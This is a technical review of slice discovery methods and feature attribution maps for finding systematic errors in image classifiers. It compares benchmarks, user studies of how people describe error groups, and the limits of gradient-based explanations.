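Plumb and colleagues count false discoveries more leniently. They consider only the top-ranked groups that a method needs to reach its discovery rate. Here those groups are A, B and C, so the false discovery rate would be 1/3. They also leave out configurations in which a method covers nothing.

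### PlaneSpot

The same paper introduces PlaneSpot, a method that clusters the images in one class using three numbers for each image. The first two are coordinates between 0 and 1, which PlaneSpot gets by reducing the classifier's own embedding of the image with scvis, a dimensionality reduction method. The third is the classifier's confidence in the correct class multiplied by a weight w.

PlaneSpot clusters these triples with a Gaussian mixture model and sets the number of clusters using the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a good fit and penalises extra clusters. It then ranks each cluster by its error rate times its number of errors. A cluster with 40 errors in 50 images (0.8 × 40 = 32) therefore ranks above one with 60 errors in 400 images (0.15 × 60 = 9).

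PlaneSpot's discovery rate depends on both the number of coordinates in its map and its use of the model's confidence. On 50 separate configurations, the rate was 0.85 with two coordinates, 0.86 with four and 0.53 with sixteen. On the 20 configurations used to choose settings, it was 0.57 without the confidence and 0.95 with the confidence weighted at w = 0.025.

### Results on drawings and photographs

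The team also planted faults in networks trained on COCO, a large collection of photographs with labelled objects. These networks had to detect animals, vehicles or furniture, and the planted slices were groups such as "zebras" or "elephants with people". Wrong training labels did not always produce the intended fault, so the team kept only the 65 of 90 configurations in which the network had learned every planted slice. They also lowered both thresholds from 0.8 to 0.5.

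| Method | Discovery rate, drawings | False discovery rate, drawings | Discovery rate, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Domino | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.38 |
| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| PlaneSpot | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.48 |

On the drawings, missed faults were a bigger problem than false ones, although the false discovery rates are low partly because the counting was lenient. There are no false discovery rates for COCO because its networks probably also have natural faults.

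Every method did much worse on photographs, even though the lower thresholds made success easier. In the worked example, those thresholds would let group D count towards slice 2 and raise the discovery rate from 1/2 to 1. PlaneSpot's lead over Domino on COCO is uncertain, since the difference is 0.10 and each figure has a standard error of 0.05.

### What makes a fault harder to find

All four methods covered a smaller share of the planted slices when a network had more of them. They often found the right images but merged several slices into one group. On average, 57% of the images in the slices that PlaneSpot missed were in such mixed groups, compared with 33% to 39% for the other methods. Plumb and colleagues looked at the maps for ten of PlaneSpot's worst cases. In eight, they could easily see the slices as separate clusters, so the failure was in the clustering step.

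Slices defined by more features were harder to find for every method except Spotlight. All the methods also had trouble with slices that depended on whether the square was in the upper or lower half of the drawing.

The number of faults can change which method works best. On COCO, Domino did better than PlaneSpot when a network had a single broad fault, such as "zebras", and PlaneSpot did better when it had several.

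Discovery rates also depend on each method's settings. On the 20 tuning configurations, Domino's rate was 0.48 with γ = 5, 0.72 with γ = 10 and 0.60 with γ = 20. The default γ in Domino's software is 1, lower than any value in this test. Barlow's rate was 0.07 with trees of depth three, which the Barlow paper uses for readability, and 0.48 with depth eleven.

The team could make these choices only because it knew the planted slices. Someone debugging a real network doesn't know the faulty slices in advance. There may also be no single best setting, because two settings of Spotlight had the same average discovery rate of 0.88 but differed in how well they found slices with five, six or seven features.

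### Which embedding should a method search?

Spotlight beat Domino on the drawings and lost to it on the photographs. Plumb and colleagues attribute part of this reversal to CLIP, which learned from photographs and probably represents them better than coloured squares. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026) tested a method modelled on Domino on photographs of dogs and images of military vehicles. The method identified artificial disturbances in the dog photographs, such as added snow or motion blur. It grouped the military images by their surroundings, but the descriptions of different groups overlapped. This may be because military images are rare in the training data of vision-language models, or because these images had less varied backgrounds than the dog photographs.

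Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023) argue in *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings* that CLIP embeddings may not suit an unfamiliar domain, and that it is unclear why clustering the classifier's own embeddings should group errors with the same cause. Their method, InfEmbed, groups test images by which training images affected the predictions.

The influence of a training image z′ on a test image z is an estimate of how much the loss on z would change if one removed z′ and retrained the network:

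I(z′, z) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

Here ∇L lists how the loss on an image changes with each weight, and H describes the curvature of the training loss. H is too large to compute for most networks, so InfEmbed approximates it and turns each image into an influence embedding μ of 100 numbers. The inner product μ(z′) · μ(z) approximates the influence, and k-means clusters the test images by their embeddings.

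If we consider only the network's last layer and ignore H, the similarity between two images is

[(y − p) · (y′ − p′)] × (x · x′),

where y is the true label written as a list of zeros and a one, p is the list of predicted probabilities, and x is the ordinary embedding. Suppose a detector gives a car only a 10% probability of being a car. Then y − p = (1, 0) − (0.1, 0.9) = (0.9, −0.9). For another car missed in the same way, the first factor is 1.62. For a tree that the detector calls a car with 90% probability, it is −1.62. Misses and false alarms therefore tend to separate, without a setting like Domino's γ.

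On ImageNet, InfEmbed found a group that contained both vine snakes and analogue clocks. The images that most increased the loss on this group all showed a clock hand, which resembles a thin snake. Errors with a common cause can therefore occur in images that people wouldn't describe with the same phrase, and a method that relies on CLIP would be unlikely to group them. Unlike Domino, InfEmbed requires the network's weights and its training data.

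On Domino's own benchmark, InfEmbed had a higher precision-at-10 than Domino in eight of nine combinations of data and fault. For rare slices in photographs, InfEmbed scored 0.65 and Domino 0.40. The evidence from SpotCheck is weaker. Wang and colleagues report that InfEmbed had a higher discovery rate than PlaneSpot (0.91 versus 0.85) but also a higher false discovery rate (0.15 versus 0.07). They used a simpler version of SpotCheck with only four varying features, but their rates for Barlow, Spotlight and Domino are identical to those in the original paper, so those rates probably come from the harder version.

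The best embedding can also depend on the fault. Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation*, planted three faults in chest X-ray classifiers and ran Domino's mixture model on seven kinds of embedding. Some included the radiologist's report or the metadata stored with the image. The mean precision-at-10 for four of them was:

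| Embedding | Spurious correlation | Rare slice | Noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 0.567 | 0.621 | 0.667 |
| Image and metadata | 0.638 | 0.761 | 0.687 |
| Metadata only | 0.538 | 0.909 | 0.364 |
| Report and metadata | 0.551 | 0.852 | 0.744 |
| All errors, without clustering | 0.472 | 0.301 | 0.672 |

Metadata did so well on the rare slice because that slice consisted of side views, and the metadata record the view. With noisy labels, only three of the seven embeddings beat the last row, which is the share of all misclassified images that had the planted attribute. This comparison also favours clustering, because Liu and colleagues took the best of up to five groups in each run, which requires knowing which images had the planted attribute.

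### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Newer comparisons have not produced a stable ranking. Yu and colleagues tested four methods on 886 settings from Domino's benchmark. Their own method, MCSD, links each image to its ten nearest neighbours in the latent space. It then looks for a group with high losses and many links between its members. The precision-at-10 was:

| Method | Spurious correlation | Rare slice | Noisy labels |
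|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 26.1% | 18.1% | 29.4% |
| Spotlight | 32.3% | 28.7% | 43.2% |
| Domino | 36.2% | 52.5% | 51.7% |
| MCSD | 47.4% | 61.1% | 60.6% |

PlaneSpot, which won on SpotCheck, came last in Yu and colleagues' comparison. One likely reason is that they ran the competing methods on CLIP embeddings, while PlaneSpot is designed to use the classifier's own embeddings. They also scored each setting on a single slice, and Domino had already beaten PlaneSpot on COCO networks with a single broad fault.

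*CB-SLICE* compares six methods on four datasets with known error slices. The figures below are for concept bottleneck models that learned the concepts first and the classes afterwards:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift | MNIST-Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Spotlight | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| HiBug2 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| GEORGE | 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
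| Domino | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| CB-SLICE | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

CB-SLICE used information that the other methods lacked. It searches among the model's concepts, which in all four datasets include the attributes that define the known slices, such as the background in Waterbirds. It also clusters only misclassified images. The comparison does not include the simple method of sorting images by true label and prediction, which did best on spurious correlations in Domino's benchmark.

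A group can have high precision-at-10 even when most of its images fall outside the known slice. On Waterbirds, about seven of Domino's top ten images belonged to the known slice, but only 17% of the whole group did. The measure also doesn't count false discoveries, because it scores only the group that best matches each known slice. Many papers use it anyway because, as *GH-ESD* explains, recall depends on how one matches slices that have split or merged.

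In most of these comparisons, the authors' own method does best. Domino scored highest on the benchmark its authors built, PlaneSpot on SpotCheck and GH-ESD on GESD. InfEmbed, MCSD and CB-SLICE also did best overall in the papers that introduced them. This need not involve dishonesty, since authors know how to tune their own method and tend to build tests around the problem it was meant to solve. But it makes the published rankings weak evidence about which method to choose for a new network.

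### Planted and natural faults

Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones. In SpotCheck, Plumb and colleagues tried gentler ways of planting them on 50 configurations. When they mislabelled half of the images in each slice, the networks learned all the intended faults in 36 configurations. With 30% mislabelled, they did so in 5. When the researchers left the slices out of the training data, the networks learned the intended faults in none of the configurations.

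The faults in the main test were therefore almost total, whereas the X-ray classifier that relied on chest drains still did much better than chance on patients without them. A network that gives the wrong answer for one specific combination of features must have learned to recognise that combination. This probably makes the slice easier to find in the network's embedding, which would favour PlaneSpot and Spotlight. Rare subgroups may not stand out in the embedding in the same way.

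Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, looked for natural faults instead of planted ones. They trained a network to detect enlarged hearts, using 223,228 chest X-rays, and clustered the test images with a simplified slice discovery method. Accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 across the 15 groups the method returned, compared with about 0.80 to 0.95 across groups defined by recorded attributes such as age, sex and type of view. They conclude that slice discovery exposes larger gaps than recorded attributes do.

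The worst group is less alarming than it looks. The network classified almost every image in it as positive, and 61% of these predictions were right. The paper's overall figures imply that about 58% of its positive predictions were right across the whole test set. The clustering used the network's predictions, so it had mostly gathered images classified as positive rather than images on which the network did unusually badly.

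The recorded attributes did not explain why the network detected 39% of the enlarged hearts in one group of X-rays showing medical devices and 15% in another. Bissoto and colleagues suggest that medical experts examine such groups to find out how they differ.

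## Do the slices lead people to true conclusions?

A slice discovery method returns a set of images, but a team that wants to fix a model needs a description such as "the model misses broccoli on pizza". The team can use it to decide which photographs to collect, or where to avoid using the model. A person usually writes the description after looking at a grid of images from the slice, and may get it wrong. If the model finds broccoli on pizza as often as any other broccoli, collecting more pizza photographs wastes effort, and retraining on them may make the model worse on other groups.

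The grid alone cannot show whether the sentence is true, because the method chose the grid's images partly for the model's errors on them. Testing the sentence requires finding other images of broccoli on pizza and measuring the model's accuracy on those. Earlier user studies, including Barlow's, asked people to describe groups of errors but did not check the descriptions this way.

### Sixty slices and fifteen viewers

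In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether slices lead people to true conclusions. They trained a ResNet18 to recognise objects in COCO photographs, without planting any faults, and chose five classes: airplane, train, giraffe, skis and broccoli. For each class they took four slices from Domino, four from PlaneSpot and four from a baseline, for a total of 60. Each baseline slice was a random selection of photographs in which the model had missed the object, which is much like what an engineer without a slice discovery tool might look at.

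Fifteen computer science students with some training in machine learning each viewed 12 slices, four from each source, without knowing which source each came from. Three students viewed each slice, and the study produced 180 hypotheses. For each slice, a student saw 20 images with the model's misses outlined in red, wrote a description, marked the images that matched it and rated how hard the slice was to describe. The instructions asked for a single concept that covered as many of the images as possible. In a pilot without this rule, people had combined separate groups in one description, such as "silhouetted giraffe OR giraffe with striped animal".

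A hypothesis counted as correct if

(accuracy on the class) − (accuracy on the described group) > 0.2,

a gap of more than 20 percentage points. Labelling every photograph for every description would have taken too long. Johnson and colleagues instead ranked the photographs of each class by their CLIP similarity to the description, looked through the top 80 and kept up to 40 that really matched. For "people feeding a giraffe", for example, the picture had to include a person, and either the person or the giraffe had to be holding food. The annotators did not know which method had produced the slice or whether the model had been right. They found at least 15 matching photographs for 136 of the 180 hypotheses and dropped the other 44.

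| Source of the slice | Correct hypotheses | Approximate count | Images that fitted the description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 18 of 51 | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 20 of 41 | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 32 of 44 | 12.9 |

(The counts are inferred from the percentages and the total of 136, because the group sizes in the paper's appendix add up to 138.)

Only Domino's advantage over the baseline was statistically significant, and it remained so when Johnson and colleagues varied the required gap from 10 to 40 points. The students also found the slices from both methods easier to describe than the random errors. Still, about half of the hypotheses from PlaneSpot and more than a quarter of those from Domino were false.

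### How a coherent slice can support a false hypothesis

Suppose a test set has 1,000 photographs of giraffes and the model finds the giraffe in 830 of them, or 83%. In 200 of the photographs the giraffe stands beside trees, and the model finds 166 of these giraffes, also 83%. A method that groups similar errors might return 18 of the 34 missed giraffes beside trees, along with two unrelated photographs. A viewer would reasonably conclude that the model has trouble with "giraffes beside trees", but this hypothesis is false, because the model does no worse on these giraffes than on others.

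In a second, messier grid, only 8 of the 20 images show giraffes with zebras. If the test set has 60 such photographs and the model finds the giraffe in 30 of them, its accuracy on the group is 50%, a gap of 33 points. This hypothesis is true even though it fits less than half of the grid, because correctness depends on how the model does on all the photographs that fit the description. The share of the grid that fits determines only the slice's coherence.

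In the study, the number of matching images did not predict whether a hypothesis was correct. Its rank correlation was 0.08 with the size of the accuracy gap and 0.06 with whether the gap exceeded 20 points. Of the hypotheses that matched at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all hypotheses from Domino and PlaneSpot. With only about 85 hypotheses, the true correlation could still be nearly 0.3, so matching more images might make a hypothesis slightly more likely to be correct, but it can't replace a test on other images.

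### Three viewers, one slice

All three viewers described the same group for only 25% of the 40 slices from Domino and PlaneSpot, including "broccoli on pizza". For 30% of the slices, all three descriptions differed. Johnson and colleagues counted agreement leniently, treating two descriptions as equivalent if either of two annotators thought they were. By this rule, 48 of the 120 pairs were equivalent, but both annotators agreed that a pair was equivalent in only 26 cases.

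Several descriptions of the same slice can be true. A model might do badly with broccoli both on pizza and under melted cheese, but students had to choose one description because they were allowed only one concept per slice. A team that asks one person to describe a slice will get only one of several plausible explanations. Johnson and colleagues suggest having several people propose descriptions and discuss them.

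### How much depends on the test images

The 44 dropped hypotheses could have changed the results. In the worst case for Domino, all of its roughly 16 dropped hypotheses were false and all nine of the baseline's were true. Domino would then have 53% correct and the baseline 45%, a lead of only eight percentage points. PlaneSpot's share of correct hypotheses could be anywhere from 33% to 65%.

The choice of comparison images matters more. CLIP tends to rank clear, unobstructed views first, and these are usually easier for the model. The model found the broccoli in 88% of the 100 photographs closest to "a photo of broccoli", but in only 58% of all the broccoli photographs. Johnson and colleagues therefore compared each described group with the 100 closest photographs of its class, so that both samples would have a similar bias. Under this comparison, a broccoli group could count as a failure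 with an accuracy of 67%, although the model's accuracy on all the broccoli photographs was 58%.

Using CLIP to find test images could also have biased the results towards Domino, which uses CLIP to form slices. A student who describes a Domino slice may pick out features that CLIP represents well, and CLIP is best at finding test images for those features. Johnson and colleagues repeated the analysis in two other ways. The first compared each group with its whole class. The second kept that comparison but ranked photographs by how much better they fitted the description than the class name, which produced enough matches to test 160 hypotheses.

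| Test | All | Random errors | PlaneSpot | Domino |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with the 100 closest photographs | 51% | 35% | 49% | 73% |
| Compared with the whole class | 37% | 20% | 41% | 53% |
| Whole class, with the new ranking | 68% | 48% | 67% | 89% |

The order of the methods stayed the same, and Domino beat the baseline significantly each time. Coherence remained unrelated to correctness. But the share of correct hypotheses ranged from 37% to 68%, so the study is better evidence for the order of the methods than for any particular success rate. In a small trial with five descriptions, the model's accuracy on matching photographs was 47% with the original ranking and 30% with the new one. This 17-point difference is almost as large as the 20-point gap that separates a correct hypothesis from a false one.

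All three tests use CLIP to find photographs, so they may favour Domino. Labelling a random sample of each class by hand would avoid this problem. The test photographs also came from the same collection as the slices, and the paper does not mention excluding those the students had already seen. In the giraffe example, suppose 10 of the 40 test photographs were ones from the original grid in which the model had missed the giraffe. If the model found 83% of the giraffes in the other 30, its measured accuracy would be 62%, and the false hypothesis would pass with a gap of 21 points.

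The study is also limited to one model, everyday objects and 20 slices per method. Each student wrote 12 hypotheses and each slice prompted three, but the significance tests treat all the hypotheses as independent, so the tests probably overstate the certainty of the results. Johnson and colleagues note that people who know a field well, such as doctors, might interpret slices differently from students.

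### Letting people test their own ideas

Several students wanted to see more images while writing, and one wanted to check "how good my label (hypothesis) was". Johnson and colleagues recommend tools that let people test a hypothesis as soon as they form it. They also suggest that such tools look for counter-evidence, because most existing tools retrieve more examples like those that prompted the hypothesis. Someone who suspected a problem with giraffes beside trees would then see some of the 166 photographs in which the model had found the giraffes.

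*Clarify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2024) lets users immediately test their description of a classifier's errors. The tool shows correct and incorrect predictions for one class side by side, and the user completes a sentence about what the misclassified images contain. CLIP then sorts all the validation images of that class by whether they fit the phrase. The user sees the result and a score from 0 to 1 for how well the phrase separates errors from correct predictions. A phrase that also fits the correct predictions, such as "giraffes beside trees", would score badly.

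Lee and colleagues tried this with 26 non-experts, who took an average of 2.7 minutes per dataset. One task used a CelebA classifier known to do badly on blond men. Of the 19 phrases listed as participants' highest-scoring, nine were "men" or "males". Others included "grey" and "females", so the score helped but didn't guarantee the right answer.

They then retrained the classifier to do equally well on images that fitted a phrase and images that did not. Accuracy on the worst group averaged 83.7%, compared with 65.8% for the best retraining method that used only class labels. This average uses each participant's most successful phrase, and identifying that phrase requires the true group labels. Only four of those 26 phrases mentioned men, while others were "smiles", "pink" and "glasses". Retraining can evidently help even when the phrase does not name the known fault, so an improvement in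 accuracy does not prove that the phrase describes the fault correctly.

Live testing has since become common in research tools. *VibE* (2025) reports interviews with seven machine learning engineers, who seldom checked their ideas about the causes of errors before changing the model or the data. The tool lets users find images that match a phrase, using CLIP, and compare the model's average performance on those images with its average on the rest, with a 95% confidence interval for each.

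One of the six engineers who tried it searched for "fruit in market" while examining an object detector's worst cluster. The search matched 77 of the cluster's 109 images, and the other 32 no longer differed significantly from the whole dataset. That lack of significance is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a smaller group has to differ more for the difference to be significant. The engineer also found that annotators had sometimes drawn a box around a single banana and sometimes around a whole bunch. The phrase correctly described where the scores were low, but much of the problem was in the labels.

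Yan and colleagues cite Johnson and colleagues' findings as a reason for letting VISLIX users test their own slices. The VISLIX and VibE papers do not report how many of their users' conclusions were correct, but there is some indirect evidence for VISLIX. Yan and colleagues retrained a person detector on images that resembled eight slices VISLIX users had saved. The detector's mean average precision, a standard measure of detection quality, rose from 75.4% to 78.8%, whereas further training on the original data lowered it to 72.7%. The saved slices helped choose training images, but as with Clarify, this does not show that the users had explained the errors correctly.

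Other evaluations examine what people prefer or how they explore. Chen and colleagues report that all four practitioners who compared HiBug2 with its predecessor preferred HiBug2 on every criterion. *Divisi* (2025), a tool for exploring subgroups of data, encouraged 13 practitioners to search more thoroughly. The tool in *Vipera* (2025) helped 20 general and four expert auditors organise their checks of image generators.

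The need for counter-evidence is clearest in a study of agents, programs that learn to choose actions by trial and error. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) compared people who watched a fixed selection of video clips with people who could search for clips of situations they chose. Those who could search typically specified a suspected trigger, then watched to see whether it changed the agent's behaviour. Four of the people with fixed clips said they had trouble confirming or refuting their ideas. One participant said that even 100 videos of the same behaviour would not help "because I need to refute".

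### Applying a description to new cases

A correct description is useful only if people can tell which new cases it covers. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) taught 20 people descriptions of what GPT-3.5-turbo, an older language model, did well and badly. Before and after the lesson, participants decided whether they would use the model for each of the same 20 multiple-choice questions.

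Afterwards, 18 of the 20 participants were better at predicting when the model would fail. But they did worse on four subjects, with accuracy falling from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning. Stringham and colleagues found that participants seemed to have applied descriptions that did not clearly fit the questions.

Some of the improvement may also have come from something other than the descriptions. No comparison group answered the questions twice without the lesson, so the study can't rule out that a second look helped. One of the largest gains, from 0% to 63%, was on questions that matched none of the failure patterns in the lesson, so participants may simply have become more willing to use the model. The descriptions came from a method that clusters embeddings and has a language model summarise each cluster. When Stringham and colleagues tested this method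 on known failure patterns, its descriptions scored at most 3.25 on a scale from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match).

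## How do these methods relate to feature attribution maps?

A feature attribution map explains a single prediction, while slice discovery looks for what many failures have in common. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) counts feature attributions among the most common explanations of trained models. Attribution maps need no list of concepts or labelled validation set, but they show much less about how often a fault occurs.

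### How the maps are made

Let S(x) be the score that a network gives to a class for image x. The simplest map is the input gradient,

M(x) = ∂S(x)/∂x,

which records how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. These maps tend to look speckled. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, found that the gradient at a single pixel can swing sharply between images that look identical to a person. Their method averages the maps of n noisy copies of the image:

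M̂(x) = (1/n) Σ M(x + noise).

About 50 copies were enough, with random noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values. The results were judged by eye, since there was no correct map to compare them with.

The gradient can also miss a feature that has already had its full effect. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). As x rises from 0 to 2, f rises from 0 to 1, but it is flat beyond x = 1. The gradient at x = 2 is therefore zero, although x is the only input and caused the whole change. Their method, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline x′, usually a black image, to the input:

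IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

In the example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so the average slope is 0.5 and x receives 2 × 0.5 = 1, the full change. In general, the attributions add up to S(x) − S(x′), a property called completeness.

Completeness does not determine how to divide the credit among inputs. Suppose a function returns the smaller of its two inputs, which change from (0, 0) to (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input. The Shapley-Shubik method, which averages each input's effect over the possible orders of changing them, gives each input half. Both sets of credits add up to 1, the change in the function's output, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one method is somewhat subjective. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023)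 notes that others have since found counterexamples to Sundararajan and colleagues' claims that integrated gradients is unique, and proves uniqueness under different sets of conditions.

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, work with a network's last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. Each filter in this layer produces a coarse grid of activations. If A(k, i, j) is the activation of filter k at position (i, j), and there are Z positions, then

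αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂A(k, i, j),

L(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ A(k, i, j)).

The first line estimates how important each filter is to the class, and the second adds up the weighted grids. Taking the maximum with zero removes evidence against the class. The result is a coarse heatmap, with only 14 × 14 cells for VGG-16.

LIME treats the network as a black box. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, divide the image into patches, grey out random selections of them and run the network on each altered copy. They then fit a simple surrogate g, usually linear, that minimises

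Σ π(z) [f(z) − g(z′)]² + Ω(g).

Here f(z) is the probability that the network assigns to the class for the altered image z, and z′ is a list of ones and zeros that records which patches are still visible. The weight π(z) is larger for altered images that resemble the original, and Ω(g) penalises complicated surrogates. The coefficients of g are the importance scores of the patches.

### What the maps show for a linear model

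Suppose a classifier works on two concept scores and predicts a collapsed lung when

S = 3 × drain + 1 × edge − 2

is positive. "Drain" is 1 if a chest drain is visible, and "edge" is 1 if the edge of a collapsed lung is.

| | Collapsed lung with drain | Collapsed lung without drain | Normal lung with drain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept scores (drain, edge) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| S | 2 | −1 | 1 |
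| Result | Correct | Miss | False alarm |
| Input gradient | (3, 1) | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Gradient × input | (3, 1) | (0, 1) | (3, 0) |

The gradient consists of the classifier's weights, so it is the same for every patient, and averaging over noisy copies does not change it. Integrated gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) multiplies each weight by the concept's score, which gives the last row of the table. If switching off a concept sets its score to zero, LIME gives the same numbers for the concepts that are present. For the first patient, the contributions are 3 and 1, which add up to 4, the difference between S = 2 and the baseline's −2.

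For a linear classifier over concept scores, attribution gives the terms of the classifier's sum, each of which is a concept's weight multiplied by its score. Sundararajan and colleagues note that practitioners already debug linear models by inspecting these products.

Grad-CAM has a similar property when the network averages each filter's grid and passes the averages to a linear layer with weights wₖ. Every derivative is then wₖ/Z, so αₖ is too. Without the maximum with zero, the cells of the map add up exactly to the class score, apart from any constant term. Most networks are not linear in their pixels, so their gradient differs from image to image and gradient times input is not an exact breakdown of the score.

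### Why a map cannot show a missing drain

The second patient in the table shows how little one can infer from a single explanation. The edge of the lung contributed 1 and the drain contributed nothing, because 3 × 0 = 0. Yet the classifier missed this patient because there was no drain; with one, S would have been 2.

A description of the whole function, such as the formula or a surrogate tree, shows that the drain counts three times as much as the edge. An error slice shows that the classifier misses collapsed lungs when there is no drain. The second patient's contributions show neither fact.

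The problem is worse with pixels, because if the image has no drain, no pixel represents one. A map can only highlight what is in the image, such as ribs and lung. If it highlighted the place where a drain would normally go, a viewer would see a highlighted patch of lung. LIME has the same limit because it greys out existing patches and never adds anything.

Changing the baseline can help. If we compare the second patient with (1, 1) instead of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives the drain an attribution of 3 × (0 − 1) = −3. For a real X-ray, this would mean comparing it with a copy that has a drain drawn in, so someone would have to already suspect that the drain matters.

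Attribution maps can also miss some features that are present. Smilkov and colleagues note that multiplying by the input hides zero-valued pixels, so a map for a black ball on a white background would never highlight the ball. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a model that calls sepia photographs "retro". No combination of visible and hidden patches can explain this, because the colour covers the whole picture.

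Attribution maps work best when the feature is visible and confined to one area. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They showed 27 graduate students ten predictions, two of them wrong. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 12 students mentioned snow as a possible feature and 10 trusted the classifier. Afterwards, 25 mentioned snow and 3 trusted it. The explanations probably helped, but the students answered the same questions twice, and some may have noticed the snow on the second look without LIME's help.

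### Testing a concept directly

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced TCAV, which measures how sensitive a class prediction is to a concept the user defines with example images. To test "striped", the user collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. A linear classifier is trained to separate the embeddings of the two sets at a chosen layer. The concept activation vector, v, is the normal to the classifier's boundary, scaled to length 1.

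For an image with embedding z, the sensitivity to the concept is

∇h(z) · v,

where h computes the class score from the embedding. This is the rate at which the score rises as the embedding moves towards "striped". The TCAV score is the share of a class's images for which the sensitivity is positive. Any set of pictures produces some vector, even a meaningless one, so Kim and colleagues typically repeat the training 500 times with different random pictures. They keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5.

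TCAV avoids the problem with absent objects because the image under test need not contain the concept. One could define the concept using some X-rays with drains, then measure a classifier's sensitivity to drains on X-rays without any. CUBIC's score works on the same principle but takes its direction vector from text.

However, the TCAV score does not measure the strength of the effect. When h is a single linear layer, its gradient is the same for every image, so the score can only be 0 or 1. A sensitivity of 0.01 would produce the same score as a sensitivity of 3.

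Kim and colleagues compared TCAV with attribution maps on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written on them. They trained four networks, each with a different proportion of wrong captions, and used accuracy on pictures without captions to estimate whether a network relied on the caption or the rest of the image. TCAV scores closely followed these estimates.

They then showed maps from two of the networks, made with SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, to 50 people, who rated the importance of the image and the caption. These people got the right answer only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were about as likely to feel very confident when wrong as when right. This was an easy case for maps in one respect, because the caption was visible and the question mentioned it.

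### When nobody knows what to look for

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations would alert people to a fault they did not already know about. They added an artifact (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. In one task, networks estimated bone age from hand X-rays, and the artifact appeared on the X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. The other tasks were grading knee arthritis and recognising ten dog breeds.

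To check that the networks relied on the artifacts, the team added each artifact to images that a network had placed in other classes and counted how many switched to the planted class. They considered a network reliant if more than 85% of the images switched, and normal if fewer than 10% did for every artifact and class.

They compared maps by structural similarity, which is 1 for identical pictures. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high. They used these measures:

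- The known-signal measure compares a reliant network's maps of images that contain the artifact with an ideal map that highlights only the artifact. It should be high.
- The unknown-signal measure compares the maps of a reliant network and a normal one on images without the artifact. It should be low, because otherwise nothing would look wrong with the reliant network.
- The false-alarm measures take a normal network's maps of images that contain the artifact, and compare them with the reliant network's maps or with the ideal map. They should be low.

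For bone age, the averages were:

| Artifact and measure | Input gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, known signal | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag, unknown signal | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag, false alarm (reliant network's map) | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Tag, false alarm (ideal map) | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Blur, known signal | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
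| Blur, unknown signal | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Blur, false alarm (reliant network's map) | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

(Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network.)

The maps highlighted the tag whether a network relied on it or ignored it. Their similarity to the ideal map was only 0.09 to 0.21 higher for reliant networks than for normal ones. For dog breeds, the input gradient scored 0.71 for reliant networks and 0.76 for normal ones, so the networks that ignored the tag looked slightly more dependent on it. A highlighted tag is therefore poor evidence of reliance unless one also knows how the map looks for a network that doesn't use the tag.

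Blur was hard to detect even when the viewer knew about it. How hard is uncertain, because another table in the paper's appendix gives 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same measure.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that attribution maps would not expose an unknown artifact, but their unknown-signal figures do not clearly show this. Excluding guided backpropagation, the figures for the tag ranged from 0.32 to 0.42 across the three tasks, which is mostly weak similarity on the team's own scale, so the networks that relied on the tag produced rather different maps from the normal networks. Whether a person would find the difference suspicious depends on how much the maps of two normal networks differ, and the tables do not include that comparison.

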